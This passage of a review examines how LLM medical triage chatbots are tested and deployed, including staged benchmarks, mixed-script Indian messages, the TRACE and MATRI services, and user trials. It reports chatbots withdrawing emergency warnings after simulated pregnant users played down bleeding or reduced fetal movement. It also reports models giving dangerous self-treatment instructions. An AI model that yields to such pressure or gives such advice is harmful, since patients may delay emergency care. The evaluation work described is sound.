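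Some replies were unsafe even when the triage was correct. For another urological emergency, two models told the patient to go to an emergency department but also gave him detailed instructions for treating himself, which both urologists judged dangerous. This supports MATRI's practice of sending only a fixed template in emergencies.

### What a single complete case can measure

None of these tests has a level that means exactly "see a clinician today". The table compares what each offered just below emergency care.

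| Test | Emergency vignettes | Next level down | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 4 | Doctor within 24–48 hours | 51.6% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, original prompt | The same 4 | Doctor within 24–48 hours | 16.7% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 28 | Assessment within 24–48 hours | 5.5% |
| Harada | 6 | Non-emergency clinic visit | 99.7–100% |
| Brown, chatbots only | 5 | Anything but an emergency department | 0% |
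| Cai and colleagues | 25 | Routine outpatient visit | 0–6.7% |

The six tests differ too much in cases, instructions and scoring to rank the systems by their rates. They also measure a coarser distinction than a three-tier router has to make. A system could do well on all six and still confuse same-day care with emergency care. MATRI, for example, sent three times as many same-day cases to emergency care as to the same-day tier.

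Complete cases are better for testing whether a system uses a particular fact. For a maternity router, a tester could write one message about leaking fluid and change only the week, from 33 to 35 to 38. Under the guidance described earlier, the first two versions belong in the emergency tier and the third in the same-day tier. If the router gives all three the same tier, it isn't using the week. A few dozen such comparisons would reveal more about how the router separates the urgent tiers than hundreds of variations in race and sex on four vignettes. Cai and colleagues similarly wrote both emergency and milder cases for each condition, so that a model couldn't succeed by reacting to the name of a disease.

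Estimating an under-triage rate requires many separate emergency cases. If the true rate is about 20%, a tester needs roughly 60 independent cases to measure it to within 10 percentage points. Repeating each case 16 times shows how consistent the system is but barely reduces that margin of error. The cases also have to be a fair sample of the emergencies that users bring, and invented cases cannot guarantee that.

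A single-message test can't show how a system would use the answer to a question it asks. In the replication, 37% of the free-text replies to patient-style messages asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with scripted patient answers, so that a model can ask questions before its advice is scored.

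## Tests with incomplete messages, follow-up turns and mixed languages

Vignettes usually state a symptom's severity and duration, but Jha et al. and Jagga et al. report that real users often leave out such context, including the stage of pregnancy. Many users also type Indian languages in the Latin alphabet, where one word can have several spellings.

Bedside triage scales offer little help with incomplete messages. *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on medical text in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, notes that the words "telephone" and "SMS" don't appear in WHO's 83-page manual for triaging sick children. When a fact is missing, a router has to guess, ask the user or pass the message to a nurse.

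### Do models ask before they advise?

In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested models on 500 cases in which the patient's information arrives in stages. They used GPT-5.5 to help rebuild the cases from online and mock consultations. A doctoral candidate in public health and a medical trainee reviewed the difficult ones. At each stage, the model receives everything the patient has written so far and replies freely. GPT-5.5 then sorts the reply into one of four actions: ask for more information, self-care or monitoring, non-urgent professional care, or urgent care.

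One example of an incomplete message is "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The chatbot should ask for more detail and give a brief safety precaution. If the user then mentions a skipped meal and a quick recovery, self-care may be enough, but weakness on one side of the body would make it an emergency.

ChatGPT-5.5 replied with nearly 200 words. It told the user to sit down and sip water, then to call 911 or get to emergency care if the dizziness was "new/severe" or came with any of 12 other symptoms. It then listed common causes and asked its questions in the last sentence. Read literally, the 911 instruction covers almost everyone, because people tend to ask about dizziness when it has just started. A dizzy reader may also give up before reaching the questions.

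The reply at least includes conditional advice, which a shorter version could keep: "Sit down. Call an ambulance if you have chest pain, trouble speaking or weakness on one side. Is the room spinning, or do you feel faint?"

Hua and colleagues ran 11 models on 269 stages from 123 cases held back for testing. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four actions, which gives rare actions as much weight as common ones. Scores ranged from 31.2 to 50.4 when models saw only the patient's text, and from 46.9 to 63.4 with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table shows how often the models chose the right action, averaged over all 11.

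| Right action | Stages | Patient's text only | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | 74 | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 49 | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent professional care | 95 | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 51 | 72.9% | 75.8% |

When the right response was to ask a question, the models given the instruction most often recommended a non-urgent appointment instead (338 of 814 replies). The instruction made them more likely to send people to a clinician, including people who could have stayed at home.

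Macro-F1 is a poor basis for choosing a router's model. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest score, 63.4, and GPT-5.5 came eighth with 50.3. But the published rates imply that Haiku missed 12 of the 51 urgent stages and gave urgent advice at 18 of the other 218. They imply that GPT-5.5 missed five and gave urgent advice at 36. GPT-5.5 is the better choice if a missed urgent case is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

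None of these figures measures how well a chatbot distinguishes same-day from emergency care, because the urgent label covers both. A reply that sent a stroke patient to a clinic the same afternoon would count as correct. The 75.8% is therefore closer to escalation recall than to exact-tier accuracy.

The staged design does show how much higher models score when a case is complete. On the half of the test cases that Hua and colleagues published, the models with the instruction were right at 73.9% of final stages, when they had all the information, but at 58.4% of stages overall. They got every stage of a case right only 34.9% of the time. Final stages are easier partly because they rarely call for a question, the action models get wrong most often.

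### Do models use the answers?

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models changed their assessments as they received more information. The models read progressively longer portions of conversations between a triage nurse and an emergency department patient, and rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level American scale. Language models had written 425 of the conversations from hospital records and teaching cases, and clinicians had written another 50.

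The models reached a weighted kappa of 0.59 to 0.70 with the correct levels when given the complete hospital record. Agreement was lower when they read the conversations, and it barely improved after the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint. Removing those turns changed the kappa by up to 0.21, while removing later turns made almost no difference. When the team moved the complaint to the end, the scores recovered once the models reached it. The models seem to depend on the complaint's content more than its position.

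When the researchers asked two of the models to list warning signs from the later turns, both found more in the sicker patients, so the models hadn't simply overlooked those turns. Yet as four of the models read on, the probability they gave to the correct level fell, on average to between a half and a sixth of its starting value.

In another test, the models could commit to a level or wait to see more of the conversation. Most committed by the halfway point, while three expert clinicians tended to wait longer. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians' kappas were between 0.887 and 0.943, and the best model's was 0.295. Nurses in real triage agree far less than these clinicians did, so the generated conversations probably made the correct level unusually clear. The gap may be smaller on real conversations, but the models did badly on cases that the clinicians found easy.

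Suppose the woman with belly pain answers a router's question by saying that she is also bleeding. If the model stays with the tier it chose for belly pain, the question has only delayed the advice. A design like TRACE's is less prone to this mistake because its rule for abdominal pain with bleeding applies whichever symptom she mentions first, as long as the program keeps the symptoms from both messages.

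### Which questions do models ask?

In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) had each of 11 models interview a simulated patient for up to ten rounds. The patient's answers came from a real emergency department record. The models could see the patient's age and vital signs from the start, but had to ask about symptoms, medicines and most of the medical history.

After two questions, the models had each obtained 18.9% to 19.8% of the facts the patient could report, and after six, 52.7% to 53.9%. By the tenth question the models differed more, with 58.1% to 68.0%. Models that mixed specific questions about symptoms with open-ended ones tended to obtain more of the facts.

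A messaging service can rarely ask ten questions, so the first one or two matter most for a router. The study's measure isn't well suited to judging those early questions because it counts every fact equally. The records held about seven facts about medicines per patient, and each counted as much as a danger sign would.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the models completed interviews and asked them to assign a triage level on the same five-point scale. GLM-4.7-Flash, which had gathered the most facts as an interviewer, did worst. It under-triaged 62.1% of patients, and its weighted kappa of 0.05 was close to chance. Claude Fable 5 had the highest kappa, 0.52, but still under-triaged 41.3%. A model that asks good questions may still rate urgency poorly, which is a reason to let fixed rules set the tier after a model has asked the questions.

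The newest models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, reported lower confidence when they placed a patient from the two most urgent levels in the two least urgent than when they answered correctly. Most of the other models were about as confident in these errors as in their correct answers, or more confident.

### Deciding, asking or handing over

A router can also hand the case over to a nurse. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) created 200 situations from 50 synthetic diagnosis cases by revealing a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of the evidence in each case. In every situation, each of the three models tested could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician.

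At least two models made different choices in 137 of the 200 cases. When the models already had all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 still asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Replacing one model with another may therefore make a router ask far more or far fewer questions.

Qwen was also not clearly good at choosing its question. It diagnosed 43.8% of cases correctly when it received the fact it had chosen and 38.1% when it received a random one, a difference that could be due to chance.

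Yang and Wu then compared Qwen's three options with a simpler choice between answering and abstaining. The extra options turned 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses into a correct one or a handover, but Qwen no longer gave a correct diagnosis in 43 of the 105 cases it had got right with the simpler choice. New errors appeared in other cases, so the overall share of wrong diagnoses hardly changed. An option to ask makes a router safer only if the model uses it in the right cases. The study can't show how often Qwen was right to ask, because its cases are labelled with a correct diagnosis but not a correct action.

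### Users who play down their symptoms

Users can also argue with a chatbot during a conversation. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya with simulated users, over more than 5,000 turns. The same language model wrote the users' messages, based on the habits of each service's real users, and judged the conversations. Two of the researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the test tool.

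The Kenyan chatbot coaches women with diabetes, some of them pregnant. When a simulated user at 32 weeks reported that her baby was moving less, the chatbot correctly escalated. She then said that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot, and by the fourth turn the chatbot agreed that this could be normal. It also withdrew its warning to a woman who reported bleeding at 18 weeks, after she attributed the bleeding to sex and said it had stopped. At first, the chatbot maintained its escalation in only two of nine such scenarios, but it did so in all nine after the team changed the instructions and the surrounding software.

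Some failures came mainly from the software around the model. One component closed the conversation whenever the user wrote something like "thanks", even right after a warning about high blood pressure following a birth. Another requested a clinician's review and then sent users back to the main menu. When one simulated mother then wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby, her message went to the menu instead of a person. A tester who read only the transcripts could easily have blamed the model for both failures.

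However, a chatbot can hold firm and still choose the wrong tier. Mittal and colleagues treat the users' objections as adding no clinical information, but a nurse would want to know that bleeding has stopped and that there is no pain. Light bleeding at 18 weeks arguably belongs in the same-day tier, yet the repaired Kenyan chatbot told the woman to go to hospital now and repeated this through six objections. The repaired South African chatbot made the opposite mistake with a child who had signs of meningitis. It refused seven times to say that waiting until morning was fine, but never advised anything more urgent than a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

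Language caused further errors in the Indian chatbot, which screens people for a breathing exercise programme. The version built on MedGemma, Google's medical model, routed the English conversations correctly but repeatedly missed short qualifiers in Hindi and in mixed Hindi and English, such as "sirf ek hafte se" (only for a week).

### Mixed languages and improvised spelling

Maternal health services handled mixed languages before chatbots could write their own answers. *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes TRIM-AI, which has sorted text messages in English and Swahili since June 2022. The team further trained a multilingual language model on about 940,000 messages from PROMPTS, a Kenyan service for pregnant women and new mothers.

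TRIM-AI estimates the probability that a message concerns each of 58 topics, such as back pain or a baby's breathing. It weights each probability by a risk score that experts set for the topic, and helpdesk staff see the messages with the highest totals first. Its weighted F1 for identifying the topic was 0.774. Because TRIM-AI ranks messages, it needs no cut-off between same-day and emergency care, and even a vague message gets a place in the queue. It processes each message separately, and staff ask any follow-up questions. AI4D, a development programme, reports that PROMPTS has since reached three million mothers.

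*Script Gap* measured how much the script a message is written in affects how models triage it. It tested eight models on 3,153 real messages about mothers and newborns in India, of which 1,774 were romanized, 1,058 were in a native script and 321 were in English. Annotators labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or "insufficient information". When they labelled 200 messages independently, they agreed on 87.5% (kappa 0.74).

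Every model did worse on romanized messages than on native script. For the five strongest, the average drop in weighted F1 was between 1 and 8 points, compared with 5 to 12 points in an earlier version of the paper. The largest gap for a single model and language was 24 points, in Nepali. To rule out differences in what people were writing about, the team also translated 453 English health messages into both kinds of script, and the average drop on these was 5.4 points.

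The table shows how the four best models labelled the real messages. The last three rows rest on only about 75 messages.

| Correct label | Model's label | English | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
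| Non-emergency | Emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Insufficient information | Insufficient information | 69.2% | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Insufficient information | Emergency | 11.5% | 28.8% | 25.0% |
| Insufficient information | Non-emergency | 19.2% | 20.5% | 22.6% |

The models identified emergencies almost equally often in the two kinds of script, but the labels they gave to missed emergencies differed more. With romanized text, they labelled fewer of these as non-emergencies and more as "insufficient information".

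Whether this is dangerous depends on how the router handles messages with that label. If it answers them normally, it misses 33.1% of emergencies in native script and 34.7% of romanized ones. If it follows up on each one and reaches the right answer, those rates fall to 21.2% and 15.3%. Treating them all as emergencies would catch just as many emergencies without a follow-up, but would raise the false-alarm rate for romanized messages to 32.6%.

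Models tend to label romanized emergencies "insufficient information" partly because they can't read them. *Script Gap* used a language model to judge, from the reasoning of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, whether Qwen had understood each message it got wrong. The judge attributed 80.6% of the errors in romanized Kannada to failures of understanding. In one example, a woman seven months pregnant wrote that she couldn't feel the baby move, and Qwen took this to be about a seven-month-old baby who wasn't moving.

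In romanized Hindi, only 27.4% of the errors were of this kind. The model usually interpreted the message correctly but chose the wrong label. When asked in romanized text what to do in the eighth month, GPT-4o described the question as a general inquiry but labelled it "insufficient information". It labelled similar questions in English and Marathi script correctly. The instructions may have contributed, because they reserve "insufficient information" for messages that are vague, incomplete or "poorly written". Under a later rule, the model should not penalise informal writing, but improvised spelling can easily look like poor writing.

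The label therefore doesn't distinguish messages that lack a fact from messages the model failed to interpret. Requesting more detail helps when a fact is missing, but if the model couldn't interpret the first message, it may not be able to interpret the reply. A router should try to interpret the message again before it sends the user any questions.

*Script Gap* tested a similar fix. The system accepts the model's first answer if it is "emergency" or "non-emergency". If the answer is "insufficient information", the model rewrites the message in its native script and reasons through it before choosing a final label. The table shows the share of emergencies that each model recognised.

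| Model | Script | Before | With the second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Native | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | Romanized | 64.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | Native | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-80B | Romanized | 63.9% | 71.5% |

Only 24% of messages needed the second pass with GPT-4o and 16% with Qwen3-80B. Applying it to every message lowered GPT-4o's recall on romanized emergencies to 51.7%. Rewriting romanized messages in native script gave slightly better results than translating them into English, as TRACE does.

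Even with the fix, the models missed 28% to 35% of emergencies. A second pass can't recover emergencies labelled harmless in the first pass, so a service needs another safeguard, such as fixed rules for danger signs. If a message remains unclear after the second pass, the router should either ask a question and include conditional advice or send the message to a nurse, rather than answer normally.

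These recall figures also depend on a broad definition of an emergency. The labelling rules count any localised pain, bleeding or dizziness as an emergency, so the woman with belly pain would qualify. So would "I feel dizzy", although Hua and colleagues would expect the chatbot to respond to that message with a question. *Script Gap* has no same-day label, so it can't show how often the models confuse same-day cases with emergencies.

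### The user who never replies

In most of these tests, the missing fact always arrives.

| Test | Where the next fact comes from | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | The next stage, whether or not the model asked | Four actions, with same-day and emergency care merged |
| Srirag and colleagues | A nurse's questions in a finished conversation | Priority among patients already in hospital |
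| Zhu and colleagues | A simulated patient who answers every question | Facts obtained, then priority in hospital |
| Yang and Wu | The case record | Diagnosis |
| Mittal and colleagues | A simulated user, who may leave once satisfied | Criteria set by each service's experts |
| *Script Gap* | Nowhere, because there is only one message | Emergency, non-emergency or unclear |

Real users sometimes don't answer a follow-up question because they put the phone down, run out of credit or take the question to mean that nothing is seriously wrong. If enough of them don't reply, asking without giving any advice does more harm than good, but none of these studies measures how many that is.

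Existing data could at least show what happens to people who don't answer. In the full set of cases from Hua and colleagues, 121 of the 168 that reach a third stage need urgent care by then. A tester could check whether the model's first reply in each of those 121 cases would have sent the patient to the right place if they had read nothing else. The current scoring can't do this because it ignores advice about symptoms the patient hasn't yet reported, so a question alone gets the same mark as a question with a clear warning about when to go to hospital.

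## Trials with users and records from deployed services

In tests with simulated patients, the test designers decide in advance what the patient knows and will say. Real users choose which symptoms to mention, interpret the reply, and act on it or ignore it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied most of these steps in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study of 1,298 people in the UK.

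### Where the advice gets lost

Doctors wrote ten scenarios for the study. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mainly a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table uses figures from Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

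| Who made the choice | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | No worse than with a model | No worse than with a model |

Adding a human user lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points for identifying the condition but only about 12 for choosing the action. The second drop is smaller partly because the models were poor at choosing the action even on their own. If every participant had passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly, about 44% of the choices of action would still have been wrong.

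Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), about half the mistakes seemed to come from users who left out important information. With so few conversations, the true share could easily be a third or two-thirds. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not their location or frequency. The model suggested indigestion, although the missing details pointed to gallstones.

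The participants had those details in front of them but often didn't know what information to give the model, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Doctors ask for the information they need. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

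Other mistakes came from the models. Two participants received the same scenario, a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache as the cause and advised rest in a dark room. The other added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst they had ever had, and GPT-4o advised going to an emergency room. Bean attributed the different advice to very small differences in wording.

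The first reply was still wrong, even with those words missing from the message. A sudden onset suggests bleeding around the brain, but a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be meningitis, and both messages mentioned all three symptoms. A fixed rule for headache with a stiff neck would have escalated both.

The model's replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Ranji adds in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that some users misinterpreted the model's first answer. A template reply reduces this risk because it gives a single instruction.

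The participants were only imagining an illness, and Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation network at Stanford University, told The New York Times that people may behave differently when asking about their own health. This could skew the results in either direction, because someone in pain has more reason to describe it carefully but doesn't start with a written summary of the relevant facts.

The models are also old. OpenAI has retired the version in the study and says its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. This should help when users leave out details, but not when a model is told the important symptoms and misjudges them. The chatbots in the study had no separate safety router, but a router would have received the same incomplete messages.

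### TRACE in service

Jagga and colleagues report that since June 2026, TRACE has triaged 152,421 messages from Noora Health's users and flagged 28,535 (18.7%) as emergencies. Only the nurses see these flags, so the records can't show how patients would respond if they saw TRACE's decisions themselves.

Nurses marked 17.8% of the live flags (about 5,080) as false alarms. TRACE's precision on the test set was 0.62, so 38% of its flags there were wrong. At that rate, about 10,840 of the live flags would be wrong.

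A different mix of messages may explain this. In the test set, TRACE flagged 26% of the messages that weren't emergencies. If everyday messages were equally hard to classify, it would have flagged at least 26% of them even if none had been an emergency. The actual share was 18.7%, so everyday messages must include many more that are obviously harmless.

It's still unclear which precision is right, because a lower false-alarm rate raises precision but a lower share of emergencies reduces it. The table shows what each figure would imply if TRACE still catches 81% of emergencies, as it did in the test.

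| | If 17.8% of flags are wrong | If 38% of flags are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies flagged | 23,460 | 17,690 |
| Emergencies missed | About 5,500 | About 4,200 |
| Emergencies as a share of all messages | 19% | 14% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 8% |

Either column is compatible with the number of flags, so the mix of messages could explain the whole difference, part of it or none.

The other explanation is that nurses overlook some false alarms. They label messages while answering them, and Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure can lead to mistakes or departures from the protocol. A flag counts as correct unless a nurse marks it as wrong, so TRACE looks more precise than it is when nurses are too busy to mark false alarms. If 38% of the flags were wrong, the nurses marked slightly less than half of the wrong ones. Nurses may also let a doubtful flag stand because sending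 the patient to a clinician feels safer than overruling the flag.

Clinicians could measure the share of wrong flags to within about five percentage points by labelling a random sample of 400 flagged messages without seeing the nurses' decisions. That is precise enough to tell 18% from 38%. Noora is already setting up a process to check the nurses' corrections.

### Counting the emergencies nobody flagged

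TRACE left 123,886 messages unflagged. Jagga and colleagues report that nurses haven't noticed more missed emergencies than before, but the test results suggest they should have noticed fewer. On the test messages, the previous system missed 64 emergencies and TRACE missed 28. If nurses reliably noticed missed emergencies, their reports of them should have fallen by more than half.

Missed emergencies are harder to count than false alarms because no flag draws attention to them. Noora's nurses read and answer unflagged messages too, a safeguard that a fully automatic chatbot lacks. But the nurses can notice only what the patient wrote, and they may be less alert when a message has no flag. The service may never find out if the patient later goes to hospital or dies at home.

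A random sample of unflagged messages would give an estimate. Based on the figures in the table, 3% to 5% of these messages describe emergencies, so clinicians who labelled 1,000 should find about 30 to 45. Estimation is much harder for a chatbot with healthier users. If only one unflagged message in 1,000 is an emergency, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

To find out who came to harm, a service has to call patients back or link their messages to hospital records, because labelling the messages doesn't show this. The English telephone triage records were linked to hospital records, but no comparable figures exist for TRACE.

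### MATRI's randomized pilot

MATRI has been in a randomized trial on WhatsApp since 27 February 2026. New users receive either MATRI or the platform's older question-answering system, which matches each question to a known intent. Jha and colleagues compared the two groups over each user's first 14 days.

| | MATRI | Older system |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 14,961 | 15,038 |
| Sent at least one substantive message | 21.4% | 20.2% |
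| Substantive messages per assigned user | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Messages about a specific symptom or condition, per 1,000 assigned users | 376 | 239 |
| Active on two or more days | 8.7% | 7.4% |

MATRI users sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.34 to 0.48 messages per user). The share of users who wrote at all was similar, so nearly all of the increase came from those who wrote sending more messages each. Because the trial assigned users at random and counted those who never wrote, the difference is good evidence that MATRI itself increased use.

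More engagement is not evidence of safety, since people may write more because the answers are useful or because the first answer left something unclear. Jha and colleagues describe their results as behavioural rather than clinical and state that more engagement doesn't establish better knowledge, behaviour or health.

Greater use makes the router more important. For every 1,000 users, MATRI received 137 more messages about a specific symptom or condition than the older system. Some of those messages may describe emergencies that the women would otherwise not have reported, and the router will catch some and miss others. The number of emergencies the router misses could therefore rise even if more women get help in time. A fair comparison has to count outcomes for all the women in each group, including those who sent no messages.

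The benchmark results may not apply to the live service either, because it started with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4-Turbo. Most escalations in the benchmark depended on the model's own label, so changing the model could substantially change which messages MATRI escalates.

Jha and colleagues review live conversations every week for possible missed emergencies, unnecessary escalations and technical faults. They use these reviews to find recurring problems, not to calculate an error rate, because clinicians haven't confirmed the labels.

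### Google's supervised clinic study

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms and history, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in October.

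A physician watched every chat live through screen-sharing and had instructions to interrupt for any of four reasons:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation with the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

None of the 100 completed chats met these criteria, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats, so there is even less evidence for each model.

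The supervisors did add or correct something in three cases, two of which concerned emergency care. In one, the supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as a future one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six chats that supervisors corrected or added to. The absence of safety stops therefore doesn't show that patients would have received adequate emergency advice without a physician watching.

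The study also excluded the people for whom a maternity router matters most. It didn't accept women with a known pregnancy or anyone with a mental health complaint, and clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care. One patient still raised a pregnancy-related concern during the chat, and another a mental health concern, because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their booking. A router that relies on a stored record of the user's life stage could go wrong in the same way.

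The study had no control group. Physicians who didn't know the source compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. For the 98 patients who attended their appointment, they found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

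The study did not compare AMIE with unaided clinicians, because in 44 of 60 completed surveys the clinician had been able to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. In 33 of those 44, the clinician found it helpful. The clinicians also had the advantage of the appointment itself. Google's parent company funded the study, according to Live Well News, and many of the researchers work for Google.

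A larger Chinese trial, described in the review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, did have a randomized control group. Its 2,138 participants saw a specialist with or without first using PreA, a chatbot that takes a history and writes a referral report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA by themselves and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. Patients also rated communication with the doctor as easier. Like the Boston study, the trial involved people who already had an appointment, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot can decide how soon someone needs one.

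### Do users follow the advice?

*Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients* compared advice from the symptom checker Ada with hospital triage for 378 people at an emergency department in Marburg, Germany. Ada's advice was less urgent than the hospital's for 34 of them. A panel of physicians judged the advice safe for 14 of the 34 and potentially hazardous for the other 20, or 5.3% of all the patients (95% confidence interval about 3.5% to 8%).

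The study included only patients in the three least urgent of the hospital's triage categories, so it can't show how often Ada would miss the most serious emergencies. The patients had already come to hospital, so the 5.3% is the share who might have been in danger if they had consulted Ada at home and followed its advice.

Other studies asked patients whether Ada's advice would change their plans. *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* reports answers from 494 people in the waiting room of a British general practice.

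| Effect of using Ada | People |
|---|---|
| No change of plan | 425 (86.0%) |
| Self-care at home instead of a GP | 23 (4.6%) |
| A pharmacy instead of a GP | 20 (4.0%) |
| Delay a same-day appointment by a few days | 20 (4.0%) |
| An emergency department instead of a GP | 6 (1.2%) |

Of the 69 who would have changed their plans, 63 would have chosen less urgent care. *Patient's Perception of Digital Symptom Assessment Technologies in Rheumatology* reported the opposite tendency among 600 patients who had used Ada. After using it, 11.3% would have seen a doctor earlier and 1.2% later, while 80.3% would have done nothing differently. The waiting-room patients had already decided to see a doctor that day, so they had more room to choose less urgent care than more urgent care.

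These figures don't measure adherence, because someone who already planned to see a doctor and received that advice would report no change while following it. The answers are also predictions, and people may behave differently when they are in pain at night or have to pay for a taxi. To measure adherence, a study would have to record what the chatbot advised and then check where each person went and when, separately for same-day and emergency advice. The closest evidence in maternity care comes from the CLIP trials, where most women accepted a referral, but a health worker made the referral in their home.

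Adherence limits how much a router can help. If it sends 90% of users with emergencies to the emergency tier, and half of those users go to hospital promptly because of the advice, it helps at most 45% of the users who need emergency care.

It can also change the cut-off between the two urgent tiers. Let f be the share of people with an emergency who follow emergency advice, and g the share of people without one who do. Assume that the rest behave as they would have after same-day advice. Emergency advice then prevents an expected harm of f × pD and adds a cost of g × (1 − p)U, so the cut-off becomes

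p > gU / (gU + fD).

If both groups are equally likely to follow the advice, f and g cancel and the cut-off is the same as before. If people with real emergencies are more likely to go because they feel worse, the cut-off falls. With f = 0.9, g = 0.6 and D = 20U, it is 3.2% instead of 4.8%. The cut-off rises if people with real emergencies are less likely to go, for example because they are too ill to travel alone.

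A well-documented report of a patient who got care late after consulting a chatbot can show that a particular failure is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens. Nobody knows how many others received the same advice and were fine, or went to hospital in time because a chatbot told them to. It is also hard to know what the patient would have done without the chatbot, and in Bean and colleagues' study the people without one chose no better. Case reports are most useful when the transcript is available, because testers can then change one detail at a time and see which changes alter the advice.

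### Trials that could measure health outcomes

Noora plans a randomized trial of its WhatsApp service, and Jagga and colleagues expect the trial to show how triage affects patients' health. The trial will evaluate the whole service, so a benefit could come from the nurses' answers or the health information as well as from TRACE. To isolate TRACE's effect, Noora would have to randomize whether nurses see its flags. Jha and colleagues, who plan to study outcomes beyond engagement, report that two ethics committees have approved a separate prospective trial of MATRI.

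*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a trial by Google and the healthcare provider Included Health. If it receives ethics approval, the trial will compare conversational AI with standard practice for patients across the United States. The announcement doesn't specify which health outcomes the trial will measure.

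Such trials need to be very large because serious harm is rare. If 1% of women suffer serious harm because they reach care late, and a chatbot prevents a fifth of those cases, a trial would need about 35,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In MATRI's pilot, only about 21% of users wrote anything substantive in the first two weeks. If only women who write can benefit, the overall reduction falls from 20% to about 4%, and the trial would need more than 800,000 women in each group.

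A smaller trial could enrol women when they first report a possible danger sign and measure how long each takes to reach a suitable hospital or clinic. Every woman would contribute a result, including those who never came to harm. The trial could also show whether women act faster when a chatbot tells them to go now than when it tells them to see someone today.
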